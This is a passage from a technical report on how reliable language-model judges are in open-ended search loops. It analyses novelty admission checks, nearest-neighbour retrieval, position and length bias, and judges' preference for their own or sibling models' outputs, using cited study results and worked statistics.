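This is good evidence that the labels are mostly right, but it comes from one professor, who may have recognised machine-written abstracts by their vagueness. One of the professor's notes called a generated idea a "generic and vague combination of standard things". The labels are less reliable for stronger generators, because their ideas are more likely to be novel.

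Changed verdicts can be counted without labels. If a judge prefers the first idea under one prompt and the second under another, at least one verdict is wrong, whichever idea is more novel. Labels are needed only to tell which prompt works better.

### How strict the judge is

When the judge gives a verdict on one candidate, as in most admission checks, the wording affects how strict it is.

Sternlicht and colleagues scored verdicts on single ideas with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to a judge's performance on novel and unoriginal ideas. On the human-only set, removing the warnings raised GPT-5.4's score from 66.6 to 76.6 and GPT-5.2's from 64.4 to 71.6, but lowered Opus 4.6's from 80.5 to 73.9 and GPT-5.1's from 75.2 to 69.2.

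Converting the scores back into counts points to a likely reason. The table shows how many of the 154 novel papers and 145 unoriginal ones each judge would have admitted.

| | Opus 4.6: novel | Opus 4.6: unoriginal | GPT-5.4: novel | GPT-5.4: unoriginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference set-up | 128 | 32 | 69 | 10 |
| Low reasoning effort | 105 | 29 | 87 | 13 |
| Related abstracts added | 128 | 33 | 87 | 13 |
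| AI-Scientist | 140 | 83 | 28 | 9 |
| Idea Novelty Checker | 143 | 105 | 144 | 113 |

With the reference prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected more than half of the novel papers. Removing the warnings probably helped by making it less strict. Opus 4.6 already wrongly rejected about as many papers as it wrongly accepted, so making it more lenient would make its judgments worse.

The last two rows come from systems that other researchers built specifically to judge novelty. AI-Scientist's novelty judge searches a database of papers for up to ten rounds. Idea Novelty Checker collects related papers, ranks them and compares the idea with the top ten. The AI-Scientist judge would have admitted 223 of the 299 papers when run on Opus 4.6, but only 37 when run on GPT-5.4 with the same instructions and papers. Both systems had lower macro-F1 than every simple prompt in the comparison. Running the AI-Scientist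 judge on Opus 4.6 cost $78 for the set, while Opus 4.6 with a simple prompt and low reasoning effort cost $2.43.

Replacing a loop's judge model, even with a stronger one, therefore requires retesting the admission check. Otherwise, the archive might grow several times faster or almost stop growing, even if the candidates stay the same.

### Comparing two sets of generated ideas

In an open-ended loop, a model usually writes both candidates in a comparison. Sternlicht and colleagues tested this case by pairing ideas from Opus 4.5 with ones from Sonnet 4.5, and ideas from GPT-5.4 with ones from GPT-5.1. Nobody knows which of these ideas are more novel, so the researchers counted only how many verdicts changed when the prompt did.

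Between 13% and 56.5% of the judgments changed, depending on the judge and the prompts. Sampling alone would have changed some of them, especially where two ideas were close. But the prompts also affected how often each model's ideas won overall. As a judge, Sonnet 4.5 preferred Opus 4.5's idea to its own in 38.3% of pairs with the reference prompt and in 66.9% when the question mentioned reviewers.

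GPT-5.4 had the largest swing on the mixed pairs but was one of the steadiest judges here, where its preference for the stronger model's ideas moved by at most 4.5 points. Individual verdicts changed more than this overall preference did, because changes in opposite directions largely cancelled out. The cancellation helps when comparing two generators, but not in a loop that acts on each verdict.

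### Ratings of creativity

Changing a single word in the prompt can also change the verdict. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, asked a model to judge solutions to practical problems. Some of the solutions used everyday objects in unusual ways. In one version of the prompt, they asked whether the solution was conventional, and in the other, whether it was unconventional. The model gave contradictory verdicts on about 20% of the solutions.

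Random error probably caused part of this. When a judge in the same study rated the same item three times, its ratings were consistent only 40% of the time. But changing the word also shifted which answer the model favoured overall, which random error alone wouldn't do.

The cutoff on a rating scale can have an even larger effect. Lu and colleagues also had models rate film plots, 150 written by people and 150 by language models, on scales from 1 to 5. The human plots averaged 2.69 and the generated ones 2.02, so the ratings did carry information. The researchers then counted a plot as creative only if it scored at least 4 for both logic and originality, where the rubric described a 4 for originality as "refreshingly different with clever elements". Only three of the 300 plots passed, all written by people. An admission check with that cutoff would have rejected almost every plot, but a lower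 cutoff on the same ratings could have kept a useful number.

### The nearest-neighbour check

A growing archive soon contains too many items to fit in a prompt, or at least too many to include every time. OMNI-EPIC and Automated Capability Discovery, both introduced earlier, therefore show the judge only the archived items most similar to the candidate.

In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025), the program first writes a short text about the new task, with its name, description, estimated difficulty, the capability it measures, an example instruction and whether the model under test could do it. An embedding model turns this text into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The program then finds the five archived tasks with the closest vectors. GPT-4o reads the new task and these five, and decides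 whether the new one is "interestingly new". The prompt suggests considering the subject, the difficulty, the capability and whether the tested model succeeded.

In a run of 5,000 attempts, GPT-4o also wrote and attempted the tasks, and 1,330 tasks entered the archive. Near the end, about a fifth of new proposals still passed the check. The text used for the embedding records whether the tested model succeeded, so the same task could have different neighbours when another model attempts it.

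OMNI-EPIC applies a similar check to tasks for a simulated robot. Its task generator is shown only a handful of archived tasks, so it may repeat one of the others. Faldor and colleagues compare the check to the literature search a scientist does after having an idea. In one run with real training, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, and the check rejected 1.

When Faldor and colleagues removed this check and stopped asking the generator for interesting tasks, the archive became less diverse. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the check, and since the check rejected only one task in 23, most of the drop in diversity may have come from changing the generator's prompt. The full system also produced more tasks that were both solved and judged interesting, but a foundation model did the judging, so this measure favours a system that uses such a model to select tasks.

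### How the choice of neighbours can change a verdict

An invented example shows how much depends on the neighbours. Suppose the candidate is "carry a parcel across a bridge with moving planks", and these are the closest tasks in the archive, where a similarity of 1 means that two vectors point in exactly the same direction:

| Archived task | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Cross a bridge with moving planks | 0.86 |
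| Cross a bridge with gaps | 0.81 |
| Carry a parcel through a maze | 0.78 |
| Deliver a box over a shifting walkway | 0.77 |
| Push a ball over a bridge | 0.74 |

If the fourth-nearest task in the archive is a reworded version of the candidate, a judge shown only three neighbours never sees it and can reasonably call the candidate new. If the program retrieves four, the judge should reject the candidate.

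The choice of embedding model also matters. The third and fourth tasks are only 0.01 apart, so another embedding model could easily swap them, which would put the repeat among the first three.

The description matters because the judge can compare only the text in its prompt. If the archive stores the fourth task under the title "Walkway delivery" and the prompt includes only titles, the judge may not detect that the tasks match, though it should if the prompt includes the full description.

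In these three cases even a perfect judge would change its verdict, because it has different information. But a judge that sees all five neighbouring tasks should give the same answer wherever the repeat appears in the list. If it rejects the candidate when the repeat comes first and admits it when the repeat comes fourth, it has made an error.

A verdict can also change for a good reason, as it does here, where the candidate would have been new before the fourth task entered the archive but is a repeat afterwards. Anyone who tests an admission check by running it at two points in a search has to separate such changes from unjustified ones, for example by freezing a copy of the archive.

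### Tests that change the earlier work

According to Sternlicht and colleagues, *An axiomatic benchmark for evaluation of scientific novelty metrics* (Liu and Zhai, 2026) keeps a paper fixed, changes the pool of earlier work, and checks whether the paper's novelty score moves in the expected direction. For example, adding the paper itself to the pool should lower its score, and removing the papers it cites should raise it. The method needs no human ratings because it checks only the direction of the change.

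The same test would suit an open-ended loop. A researcher could add a reworded copy of a candidate to the archive and see whether the admission check then rejects the candidate, or remove the candidate's closest neighbour and see whether the check becomes more lenient. But Liu and Zhai's benchmark concerns scores for scientific papers, so it doesn't measure how an admission check behaves inside a loop.

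Sternlicht and colleagues' retrieval experiment comes closer to an admission check. For each idea, a search tool found five abstracts of earlier papers, and the judge assessed the idea's novelty against them. On the mixed pairs, scores rose by 15.6 points for Opus 4.5 and 12.3 for Sonnet 4.5, stayed the same for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, and fell for the other two models.

An average score can stay nearly the same while many verdicts change. When GPT-5.4 judged the human and generated ideas one at a time, the abstracts raised its macro-F1 by only 1.9 points. Its published scores correspond to 224 correct verdicts out of 308 without the abstracts and 227 with them. But 22 correct verdicts became wrong with the abstracts, so 25 wrong ones must have become correct, for a total of 47 changed verdicts.

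To find out why, the researchers read ten of the cases in which a correct verdict became wrong. They chose only cases in which all three calls agreed before and after, so random error is an unlikely cause. These cases show how retrieved items can mislead a judge, but not how often.

In five of them, GPT-5.4 had correctly called a human idea novel but now rejected it. Sometimes one retrieved paper resembled the idea's main theme, and the judge dismissed the rest as a minor extension. At other times it matched each part of the idea to a different paper. One idea combined two methods for measuring distances between distributions. Without the abstracts, GPT-5.4 noted that neither method was new but credited the combination, as the human reviewers had. When shown a paper on each method, it called the idea a direct combination of existing ingredients.

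This second error would be especially harmful in an open-ended loop, where new candidates often combine archived ones. In OMNI-EPIC, for example, a robot had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments. The system then proposed and accepted a bridge with both, which the robot also learned to cross. A judge that rejected tasks whose parts each appeared in a neighbouring task would have excluded this one, and the search would have missed that step.

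The other five cases went in the opposite direction. GPT-5.4 had correctly rejected a generated idea as a loose mixture of known components. When given five abstracts, none of which covered the whole idea, it judged the idea novel. The prompt may have encouraged this, because the researchers had also changed the definition of novelty to refer to the papers provided. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of the abstracts and the new definition.

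Whether that would be an error in a loop depends on what the archive is for. A search for new scientific ideas needs candidates that are new to the world, and comparing them with five neighbours is a poor test of that. In a search for varied training tasks, admitting a familiar idea is correct if the archive really contains nothing similar, because candidates only need to be new to that archive.

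More searching didn't solve the problem in Sternlicht and colleagues' tests. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, could search the web without limit before judging each idea. It reached a macro-F1 of 78 on the human and generated ideas, 11 points below Opus 4.6 with five retrieved abstracts, and cost ten times as much.

### An archive that grows without spreading out

QD-Rec, the search for recommendations, finds the three neighbours for its novelty check by embedding the item's profile together with the reason for recommending it. In its marketing searches, which look for customers who might buy a product, a customer profile averages about 685 words and the reason is two to six sentences, so the embedding probably depends mostly on the customer. But the prompt tells the judge to ignore differences between customers and decide whether the reason is new. If an earlier entry gave the same reason for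 a very different customer, it might not be among the three neighbours the judge sees.

Ishida and colleagues didn't test this possibility, but they did repeat some searches with another embedding model. The simplest version of their method is the most informative here, because it picks items at random and writes each reason without looking at the archive. The embedding model can then affect the archive's size only through the neighbours that the program retrieves and a filter that removes near-duplicates. These are the sizes after 1,000 evaluations, with Claude Haiku 4.5 writing the reasons:

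| Search | Original embeddings, mean of five runs | New embeddings, one run |
|---|---|---|
| Children's books | 233 | 282 |
| Companies for Disney to acquire | 143 | 141 |
| Machine-learning papers | 468 | 538 |
| Customers for a 3D printer | 80 | 99 |

Three of the four archives grew by 15% to 24% more with the new embeddings. For the books, the difference is far larger than the variation between the original runs. The judge and its prompt were the same, so the choice of neighbours may well have changed the judge's verdicts. The other possible cause is the near-duplicate filter, which would reject fewer entries because the new embeddings spread them further apart. The new runs also used slightly smaller batches. The experiment shows that the embedding model affects what enters the archive, but not how much of that effect comes through the judge.

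In QD-Rec, the archive also kept growing throughout each search, but its diversity (one minus the average similarity between all pairs of entries) changed little after about the first 100 evaluations. This looks like an effect of the admission check. Ishida and colleagues suggest that the judge compares each candidate only with its nearest neighbours, and so admits reasons that differ from those neighbours but lie within the region the archive already covers. They inferred this from the curves and didn't test a different number of neighbours or a different admission rule.

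The curves would also look much the same if the judge were admitting repeats. Suppose an archive has *n* entries with average diversity *D*, and the search adds an exact copy of every entry. Each copy has no distance from its original, but there are only *n* such pairs among *n*(2*n* − 1). The new average is

*D* × 2(*n* − 1) / (2*n* − 1)

For an archive of 100 entries, this is 0.995*D*, so doubling the archive with nothing but copies would lower its measured diversity by half a percent. QD-Rec's final archives never contained the same item twice, so they held no exact copies, but different items could still come with much the same reason. Diversity would stay steady whether the judge finds real distinctions within familiar territory or keeps admitting slight variations. Telling the two apart would require comparing the reasons themselves, with the item profiles removed.

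## Effects of order and length

A judge's verdict can change when the candidates are in a different order, even if the question and the archived items stay the same. To measure this with a swap test, the tester asks the judge to compare two candidates, repeats the question with their order reversed, and counts how often the same candidate wins both times.

A different winner after one swap doesn't prove position bias, because random error can also change a verdict. Suppose two judges each compare a bridge task with a maze task 20 times in each order:

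| | Picks the bridge when it comes first | Picks the bridge when it comes second |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Judge B | 19 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Both judges pick the bridge in 24 of 40 trials. Judge A makes random errors but ignores order, picking the bridge 60% of the time in either position. Judge B strongly favours whichever task comes first, picking the bridge 95% of the time when it is first and 25% when it is second. If each judge had compared the tasks only once in each order, the chance that it would choose differently the second time is 48% for Judge A (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) and about 73% for Judge B (0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.25).

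Repeating each order many times exposes the difference, but it is expensive. A cheaper method is to swap many pairs once and look at the direction of the reversals. Let *p* be the probability that the judge picks the bridge when it comes first, and *q* the probability when it comes second. The judge picks the first position both times with probability *p*(1 − *q*), and the second position both times with probability (1 − *p*)*q*. The difference is

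*p*(1 − *q*) − (1 − *p*)*q* = *p* − *q*

If a judge's only errors are random, *p* equals *q* and the two kinds of reversal are equally common, as they are for Judge A (24% each). For Judge B, the rates are 71% and 1%. The method misses position bias when a judge favours the first position on some pairs and the second on others, because the two effects cancel.

*BayesJudge* (2026) sorts reversals in judgments of summaries by the position the model chose both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave conflicting verdicts on 908 pairs. It chose the second position both times on 794 of them and the first position both times on only one, an imbalance that random error could not produce. For DeepSeek V4-Flash the counts were 68 and 38, so random error could explain most of its reversals. GPT-4o-mini favoured the second position on 273 pairs and the first on 27, although it had leaned towards the first answer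 in Yagubyan's experiment. The direction of a model's bias can therefore change, and a loop's designer has to measure it with the loop's own prompt and candidates.

### Research ideas judged by experts and by models

Research ideas are closer to what an open-ended loop judges than summaries are. In *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 14 language models and five research agents, each built on two base models, received the titles and abstracts of the papers cited in a published article and proposed a new method. A panel of 105 computer science researchers made over 6,000 comparisons between pairs of proposals written from the same abstracts, without knowing which systems had written them. They judged overall quality, novelty, feasibility, significance and specificity. The novelty criterion covered both uniqueness and "substantive depth", so a more detailed proposal could deserve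 to win on novelty.

At least two experts judged each of 3,888 pairs, and they gave the same verdict only 56.8% of the time on overall quality and 54.4% on novelty. If these pairs had the same mix of wins and ties as the whole benchmark, chance would produce about 41% agreement on overall quality, and kappa would be about 0.27. Chen and colleagues also report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61, which is hard to reconcile with 56.8% agreement. Their alpha treats a tie as halfway between a win and a loss, but that could raise chance-corrected agreement only to about 0.39.

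The discrepancy affects how to interpret the judges' results. Fourteen models judged the same proposals and received half a point whenever the experts had declared a tie. On overall quality, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored highest, at 72.56%, and GPT-4o lowest, at 59.52%. Random guessing would score 50.57%. On novelty, Gemini scored 68.48%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the judges can't reliably reproduce expert preferences. But if experts agree only 56.8% of the time, one expert's verdicts would score at most about 62% against another's, which most of the judges exceeded. If the alpha is right, a second expert would score between 72% and 77%, and only the best judge reaches that range.

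For the swap test, 11 of the judges compared 500 pairs in both orders. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was not among them, because its original version was no longer available. These are the results for overall quality:

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, swapped order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 92.5% | 66.9% | 67.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.4% | 64.6% | 65.9% |
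| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.1% | 69.5% | 68.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 86.6% | 64.5% | 64.5% |
| Kimi K2 (Thinking) | 83.8% | 70.2% | 70.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | 79.3% | 66.9% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 78.2% | 64.1% | 63.7% |
| OpenAI o3 | 77.8% | 63.5% | 63.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71.3% | 67.8% | 67.2% |
| Mistral Large | 70.6% | 66.0% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 62.6% | 60.9% |

GPT-4o changed its verdict on 55% of the pairs when the order of the proposals was swapped, but its accuracy fell by only 1.7 points. The better proposal was equally likely to come first or second, so a judge that favours one position gains about as many correct answers from a swap as it loses.

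The table also allows a rough estimate of how accurate the stable verdicts are. A judge that picks a different winner in each order is right exactly once, so its accuracy on those pairs is 50%. The rest of its score comes from pairs on which it picked the same winner both times. Leaving aside ties, GPT-4o was right on about 76% of those pairs and Qwen3-Max on about 68%, so a verdict that stays the same when the order is swapped deserves more trust than one that changes. GPT-4o's higher figure doesn't make it the better judge, since its stable verdicts cover fewer than half the pairs, probably the easiest ones.

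Chen and colleagues don't report how often the judges changed their verdicts when the order stayed the same, or which position they favoured. Some of the reversals are probably due to random error.

Older models depended even more on order when they ranked scientific hypotheses. For *ResearchBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a program extracted the main hypothesis from each of 1,386 papers in 12 fields and generated 15 weaker alternatives. Judges compared the published hypothesis with each alternative in both orders, and many largely preferred whichever came first. Reversing the order changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choice on 19.17% of pairs, GPT-4o's on 61.5% and Llama 3.1 8B's on 91.67%. Liu and colleagues attributed 83 of the 100 ranking errors they examined to order.

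Llama 3.1 70B chose the generated alternative in both orders on 52.67% of pairs and the published hypothesis in both orders on only 8.17%. If the published hypotheses were better, most of its consistent verdicts were wrong.

Order also affects newer judges in some research comparisons. In *Tampered ML* (2026), judges chose between an original piece of machine-learning research and a copy with a planted flaw. They often picked the original in one order but not the other. Claude Opus 4.7 then checked the explanations the judges had given in the order they got right. For the more capable judges, more than 86% of those explanations identified the planted flaw, and for Claude Opus 4.6, 92% did. These judges could find the flaw, so their correct choices were not lucky guesses, but the order affected whether they rejected the flawed version.

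### Repeatable judges with strong position bias

A judge that always favours the same position gives the same verdict every time a comparison is repeated in the same order. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports two judges that nearly always favoured one position. The study tested 21 judges on general answer quality, not interestingness, at temperature zero and with built-in reasoning off or minimal. Most of the judges repeated each comparison three to five times.

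Qwen 3 8B had the highest test–retest reliability in the study, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.992 across repeated runs on MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human preferences. When the order of the answers changed, it reversed its verdict on 18.9% of the same pairs, and on 36.7% of pairs in JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 on MT-Bench and reversed 12.2% of its verdicts there. Since both judges' verdicts almost never changed when the order was fixed, nearly all of these reversals must come from the change in order.

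Norman and colleagues also measure position bias as the difference between the first answer's share of wins and one half. They call a difference above 0.10 severe, and report 0.192 for Qwen and 0.125 for Gemini. These numbers are harder to interpret than the reversal rates. If a judge must pick a winner, the difference can't exceed half the reversal rate, or about 0.09 for Qwen. Qwen's reported figure may be higher because of ties, which count as wins for neither answer.

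Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to have almost no position bias in this study, reversing 3.8% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 2.2% on JudgeBench when the answers were swapped. In *Tampered ML*, the same model had one of the most visible position biases. A swap test on ordinary questions and answers is therefore a poor guide to how a judge will behave when it compares research designs.

Scoring candidates one at a time means the judge doesn't choose between two positions, but the order of the criteria in the scoring prompt can still affect the result. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) varied this order in scoring rubrics. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, the judge with the least average bias, replacing scores from one fixed order with scores averaged over balanced orders changed the top-ranked answer in 21% to 38% of cases.

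### When a preference for length is an error

A judge has a length bias if it wrongly picks the longer candidate more often than it wrongly picks the shorter one. A judge that usually picks the longer candidate doesn't necessarily have this bias, because the longer candidate may usually be better. If experts prefer the longer proposal in 60 of 100 pairs, a perfect judge will too.

Chen and colleagues counted how often their experts and judges chose the longer proposal. They included only pairs from systems of similar overall strength, so that differences between systems would distort the comparison less.

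| | Judges chose the longer | Experts chose the longer |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 58.9% | 55.8% |
| Novelty | 58.8% | 52.8% |
| Feasibility | 50.9% | 56.5% |
| Significance | 62.0% | 55.6% |
| Specificity | 58.1% | 58.7% |

The gap on novelty is larger than it looks, because random errors would pull a judge's rate of choosing the longer proposal towards one half. A judge that agreed with the experts two-thirds of the time, and whose errors were unrelated to length, would choose the longer proposal about 51% of the time (0.528 × 0.667 + 0.472 × 0.333). The judges' actual rate was almost eight points higher. On feasibility, where they agreed with the experts less often, the same calculation also gives about 51%, which matches their actual rate. They seem to have favoured length when judging novelty but not feasibility.

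Judges may prefer longer proposals for reasons other than length, such as more equations or a more impressive structure. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) separated some of these features. In one test, GPT-5.5 chose between two answers with the same content, one of which also had source labels and other marks of evidence. It picked the answer with these additions 85.8% of the time. Versions that only added length didn't reproduce the full effect, while versions with source labels came closest.

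*Reliability without Validity* found almost no relationship between the difference in answer length and the judge's choice, with a correlation below 0.011 for all 21 judges. This is evidence against length bias only if longer answers were no better or worse than shorter ones. The study also used a single prompt, which asked about answer quality.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reports the strongest link between length and a judge's ratings. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 2,500 responses from 25 models for verbosity, and 151 people rated 300 of the same responses. Averaged by model, the judges' ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for the people's ratings.

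Noise in the human ratings explains some of that gap. Their reliability was only 0.31, so even a perfect relationship with length would have produced a correlation of about 0.56 (the square root of 0.31). Correcting for this raises the human correlation from 0.44 to about 0.79, but the estimate is very uncertain because it covers only 25 models.

Raters said how far they agreed that the AI "provided more information than what was asked for", which long responses often do. The result shows that these judges' ratings of excess information closely follow length, but not that the judges find longer responses better or more interesting. Raters judged originality with a separate statement. Prompts that ask for depth or detail still call for caution, since the judge may use length as a substitute for either.

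A more direct test for open-ended search is to shorten the candidates and see whether their originality scores change. *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (2026) did this with ideas from people and from ChatGPT-4o, using ChatGPT-4o itself and two automatic scoring systems, OCSAI and CLAUS, as raters. Given the full text, all three rated ChatGPT-4o's ideas as more original than those of both the more creative and the less creative people. Given only the core of each idea, they rated ChatGPT-4o's ideas below those of the more creative people, though for OCSAI the difference was only marginally significant. Human raters scored the more creative people's ideas above ChatGPT-4o's even with the full text. Elaboration had evidently raised the automatic scores of ChatGPT-4o's ideas relative to those of the more creative people.

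### What the remedies leave uncorrected

The usual remedy for position bias, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends, is to ask in both orders and record a tie if the winner changes. This prevents position alone from deciding the winner. But in an open-ended loop where a new candidate must win to replace an archived one, every tie keeps the archived one in place. Suppose the bridge task from the earlier example is new and the maze task is already archived. Judge B picks the bridge in 60% of its trials, but the bridge wins in both orders only 24% of the time (0.95 × 0.25), so the maze stays in the archive 76% of the time. Even with Judge A, which has no position bias, the maze stays 64% of the time.

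A tie also suggests that the candidates are about equally good, but the planted flaws in *Tampered ML* show that this can be wrong. When a capable judge contradicts itself, it makes sense to read its reasons or ask a different judge before recording a tie. The rule also doesn't correct errors that persist when the candidates' order is swapped, such as Llama 3.1 70B's preference for generated hypotheses.

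Choosing the order at random for each comparison takes less computation than judging every pair in both orders. It stops the loop from consistently favouring new or archived candidates because of their place in the prompt, but each verdict still depends partly on the order chosen, so the bias becomes random error. *Searching for Sound-Meaning Collisions* (2026), a study of translated puns, reports that order still influenced the judges' choices after randomisation. Running several trials, split evenly between the two orders, reduces this error, but a judge that always picks the first position will produce a draw however many trials there are.

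Another approach is to estimate the order effect statistically. *DIAL* (2026) adds a term for order to a model of paired comparisons, so that the estimate of which candidate is better accounts for position. *LLMAdBench* (2026) estimated such a term for eight judges of chatbot responses containing advertisements. Most favoured the second version, Llama 4 Maverick favoured the first, and only GPT-5.4 had no detectable preference in either condition. Correcting for the average effect works well when ranking systems over many comparisons, but it can't settle a single admission decision if the effect varies from pair to pair.

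The same limit applies to statistical corrections for length. Chen and colleagues fitted the experts' votes with the formula

P(*i* beats *j*) = σ(*sᵢ* − *sⱼ* + β(log *Lᵢ* − log *Lⱼ*))

where *s* is the strength of the system that wrote a proposal, *L* is the proposal's length, β is the estimated advantage of extra length, and σ converts the total into a probability. For novelty, the adjusted ranking of systems had a correlation of 0.85 with the original one. But many proposals from low-ranked systems were short because they lacked a worked-out method, and in such cases the adjustment may remove a real difference in quality along with any bias.

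Matching candidates for length has a similar drawback. Cutting them all to the same number of words can remove the detail that makes one of them new, and padding the shorter one adds useless text. Rewriting both in a common format, as Sternlicht and colleagues did with their two-part plans, removes some differences in presentation but works only if the rewriter keeps what matters. Even at equal lengths, a judge can favour a candidate for its source label or technical vocabulary.

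Telling the judge to ignore presentation can make it less able to recognise real differences. Zhao and colleagues tested increasingly strict instructions to disregard citations. With no such instruction, judges chose the slightly worse answer because of its citations in up to 50.5% of cases, and the strictest instructions reduced this to zero. But under the strict prompts, judges also declared ties on pairs where one answer was clearly more complete. Two human annotators had independently preferred the more complete answer in 91 of 100 such pairs. A better procedure first rewrote both answers without the citation formatting, keeping their reasoning and any gaps in it, and then compared them. With this procedure, judges picked the better answer in at least 96.5% of cases. The experiment concerned citations, so it is still unclear whether the same procedure would remove a preference for length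 without discarding what makes a candidate interesting.

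## Preference for a model's own outputs and those of its family

A judge may rate its own writing highly because it is biased or because the writing is good. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 clinical questions from physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told who had written them. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the other seven judges also liked Opus 5's answers best. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers above 89.5% of the competing ones, while the other judges ranked them above only about half. Sol was therefore more biased towards its own answers than Opus 5 was, even though it ranked them less highly.

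Researchers need another judgment of the same text to separate bias from quality. They have used other models' verdicts, human scores and panels of reference judges. Most of these studies measure the general quality of answers, not how novel or interesting they are.

### Every judge rates every writer

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family supplied a judge and a set of answers to 194 prompts. Every judge compared every pair of answers in both orders, which made 9,312 judgments. No judge saw text that it had written itself, so the study measures family preference only. An answer scored 1 if it won in both orders and 0.5 if the winner changed. These are the average scores:

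| Family | Its answers, rated by its own judge | Its answers, rated by the other three judges | Rival answers, rated by its own judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.460 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.486 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.486 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.501 |

The Qwen and Yi judges favor their own families equally. If we keep the answers fixed and change the judge, each family's answers gain 0.076 from having a judge of the same family. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 0.160 more than the others, while the Yi judge gave Yi's answers 0.004 less. These gaps make Qwen look much more biased than Yi because they also reflect the quality of the answers, and Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest.

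The algebra shows what went wrong. Let *b*(*c*) be the general strength of writer *c*, and let γ(*j*, *c*) be judge *j*'s particular leaning towards that writer. The average score is then

P(*j*, *c*) = 0.5 + *b*(*c*) + γ(*j*, *c*)

Comparing a family with its rivals under its own judge gives 4/3 × (*b* + γ), which combines the family's strength, *b*, with the judge's bias toward it, γ. Comparing different judges on the same family's answers removes *b* and leaves 4/3 × γ. By this second method, all four families show a positive preference for their own answers, from 0.034 for Llama to 0.084 for Gemma, with an average of 0.067.

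The factor of 4/3 appears because every win for one family is a loss for another. When a Llama judge favours Llama over Yi, it lowers Yi's score from outside judges, which makes the Yi judge's preference for Yi look larger. If all four judges favoured their own families equally, an average of 6.7 points would mean a preference of about 5 points in each comparison.

The direction of the effect is well supported, but its size is less certain. A repeat with smaller judges at higher numerical precision gave 0.066. Without the Qwen judge, the average fell to 0.037. The judges changed their verdict on 55.4% of pairs when the order was reversed, and scoring those pairs as draws hides any family preference on them. On the remaining pairs the preference was 0.211, but these are a selected group that gives more weight to the judges less affected by order.

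### A regression with human scores

Comparing judges with one another can't show which of them is right. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, therefore added human scores. Nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts and rated all 5,364 answers on six criteria, such as completeness and helpfulness. Three trained annotators rated each answer on the same criteria. The researchers then fitted this regression:

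*R* = α + δⱼ + βⱼ*H* + γⱼ*S* + λ*F* + η + ε

*R* is judge *j*'s rating of an answer and *H* is the average human rating. *S* is 1 if the judge wrote the answer, and *F* is 1 if another model from the judge's family wrote it; otherwise each is 0. The other terms allow for a baseline (α), the judge's general strictness (δ), how closely its ratings follow the human ones (β), the criterion (η) and leftover error (ε).

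If the same-family coefficient λ were 0.02, a judge would rate an answer from a sibling model 0.02 higher than one from an unrelated model when people gave both answers the same score on the same criterion. γ is the equivalent coefficient for the judge's own answers. In the paper's illustration, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25, so if people give two answers 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.4 to the other model's answer and 0.65 to its own.

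The real effects were much smaller, with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favouring their own answers by about 0.02. That is still enough to change how models rank, because most average ratings lay between 0.90 and 1.0. Two older Claude models showed almost no preference for their own answers, and Llama 3 8B rated its own answers too low, mainly on faithfulness to the source. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges didn't.

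Errors in the human scores could produce some of this apparent bias. Agreement between the annotators was low, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of three such ratings has a reliability of about 0.54, so the regression would correct for roughly half of a real difference in quality. The rest would look like self-preference in any strong model that recognises good answers, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the strongest. These errors can't explain all of the bias, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet also raised the scores of the much weaker Claude v2. Spiliopoulou and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the human scores with ratings from an unrelated model family.

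### Weak judges can look biased

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured self-preference as how often a judge picked its own response over a rival's, minus how often a panel of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 picked the judge's response. On a sample of 100 pairs, the panel agreed with human annotators 74% of the time.

Subtracting the reference panel's rate can reverse a conclusion about self-preference. Qwen2.5-72B picked its own responses over those of Llama 3.1 70B in 52.3% of comparisons, while the Llama model picked Qwen's responses in 50.0%. Those two rates suggest a slight bias in at least one of the models, but the reference panel picked Qwen's responses in 54.5%, so Qwen had slightly underrated itself.

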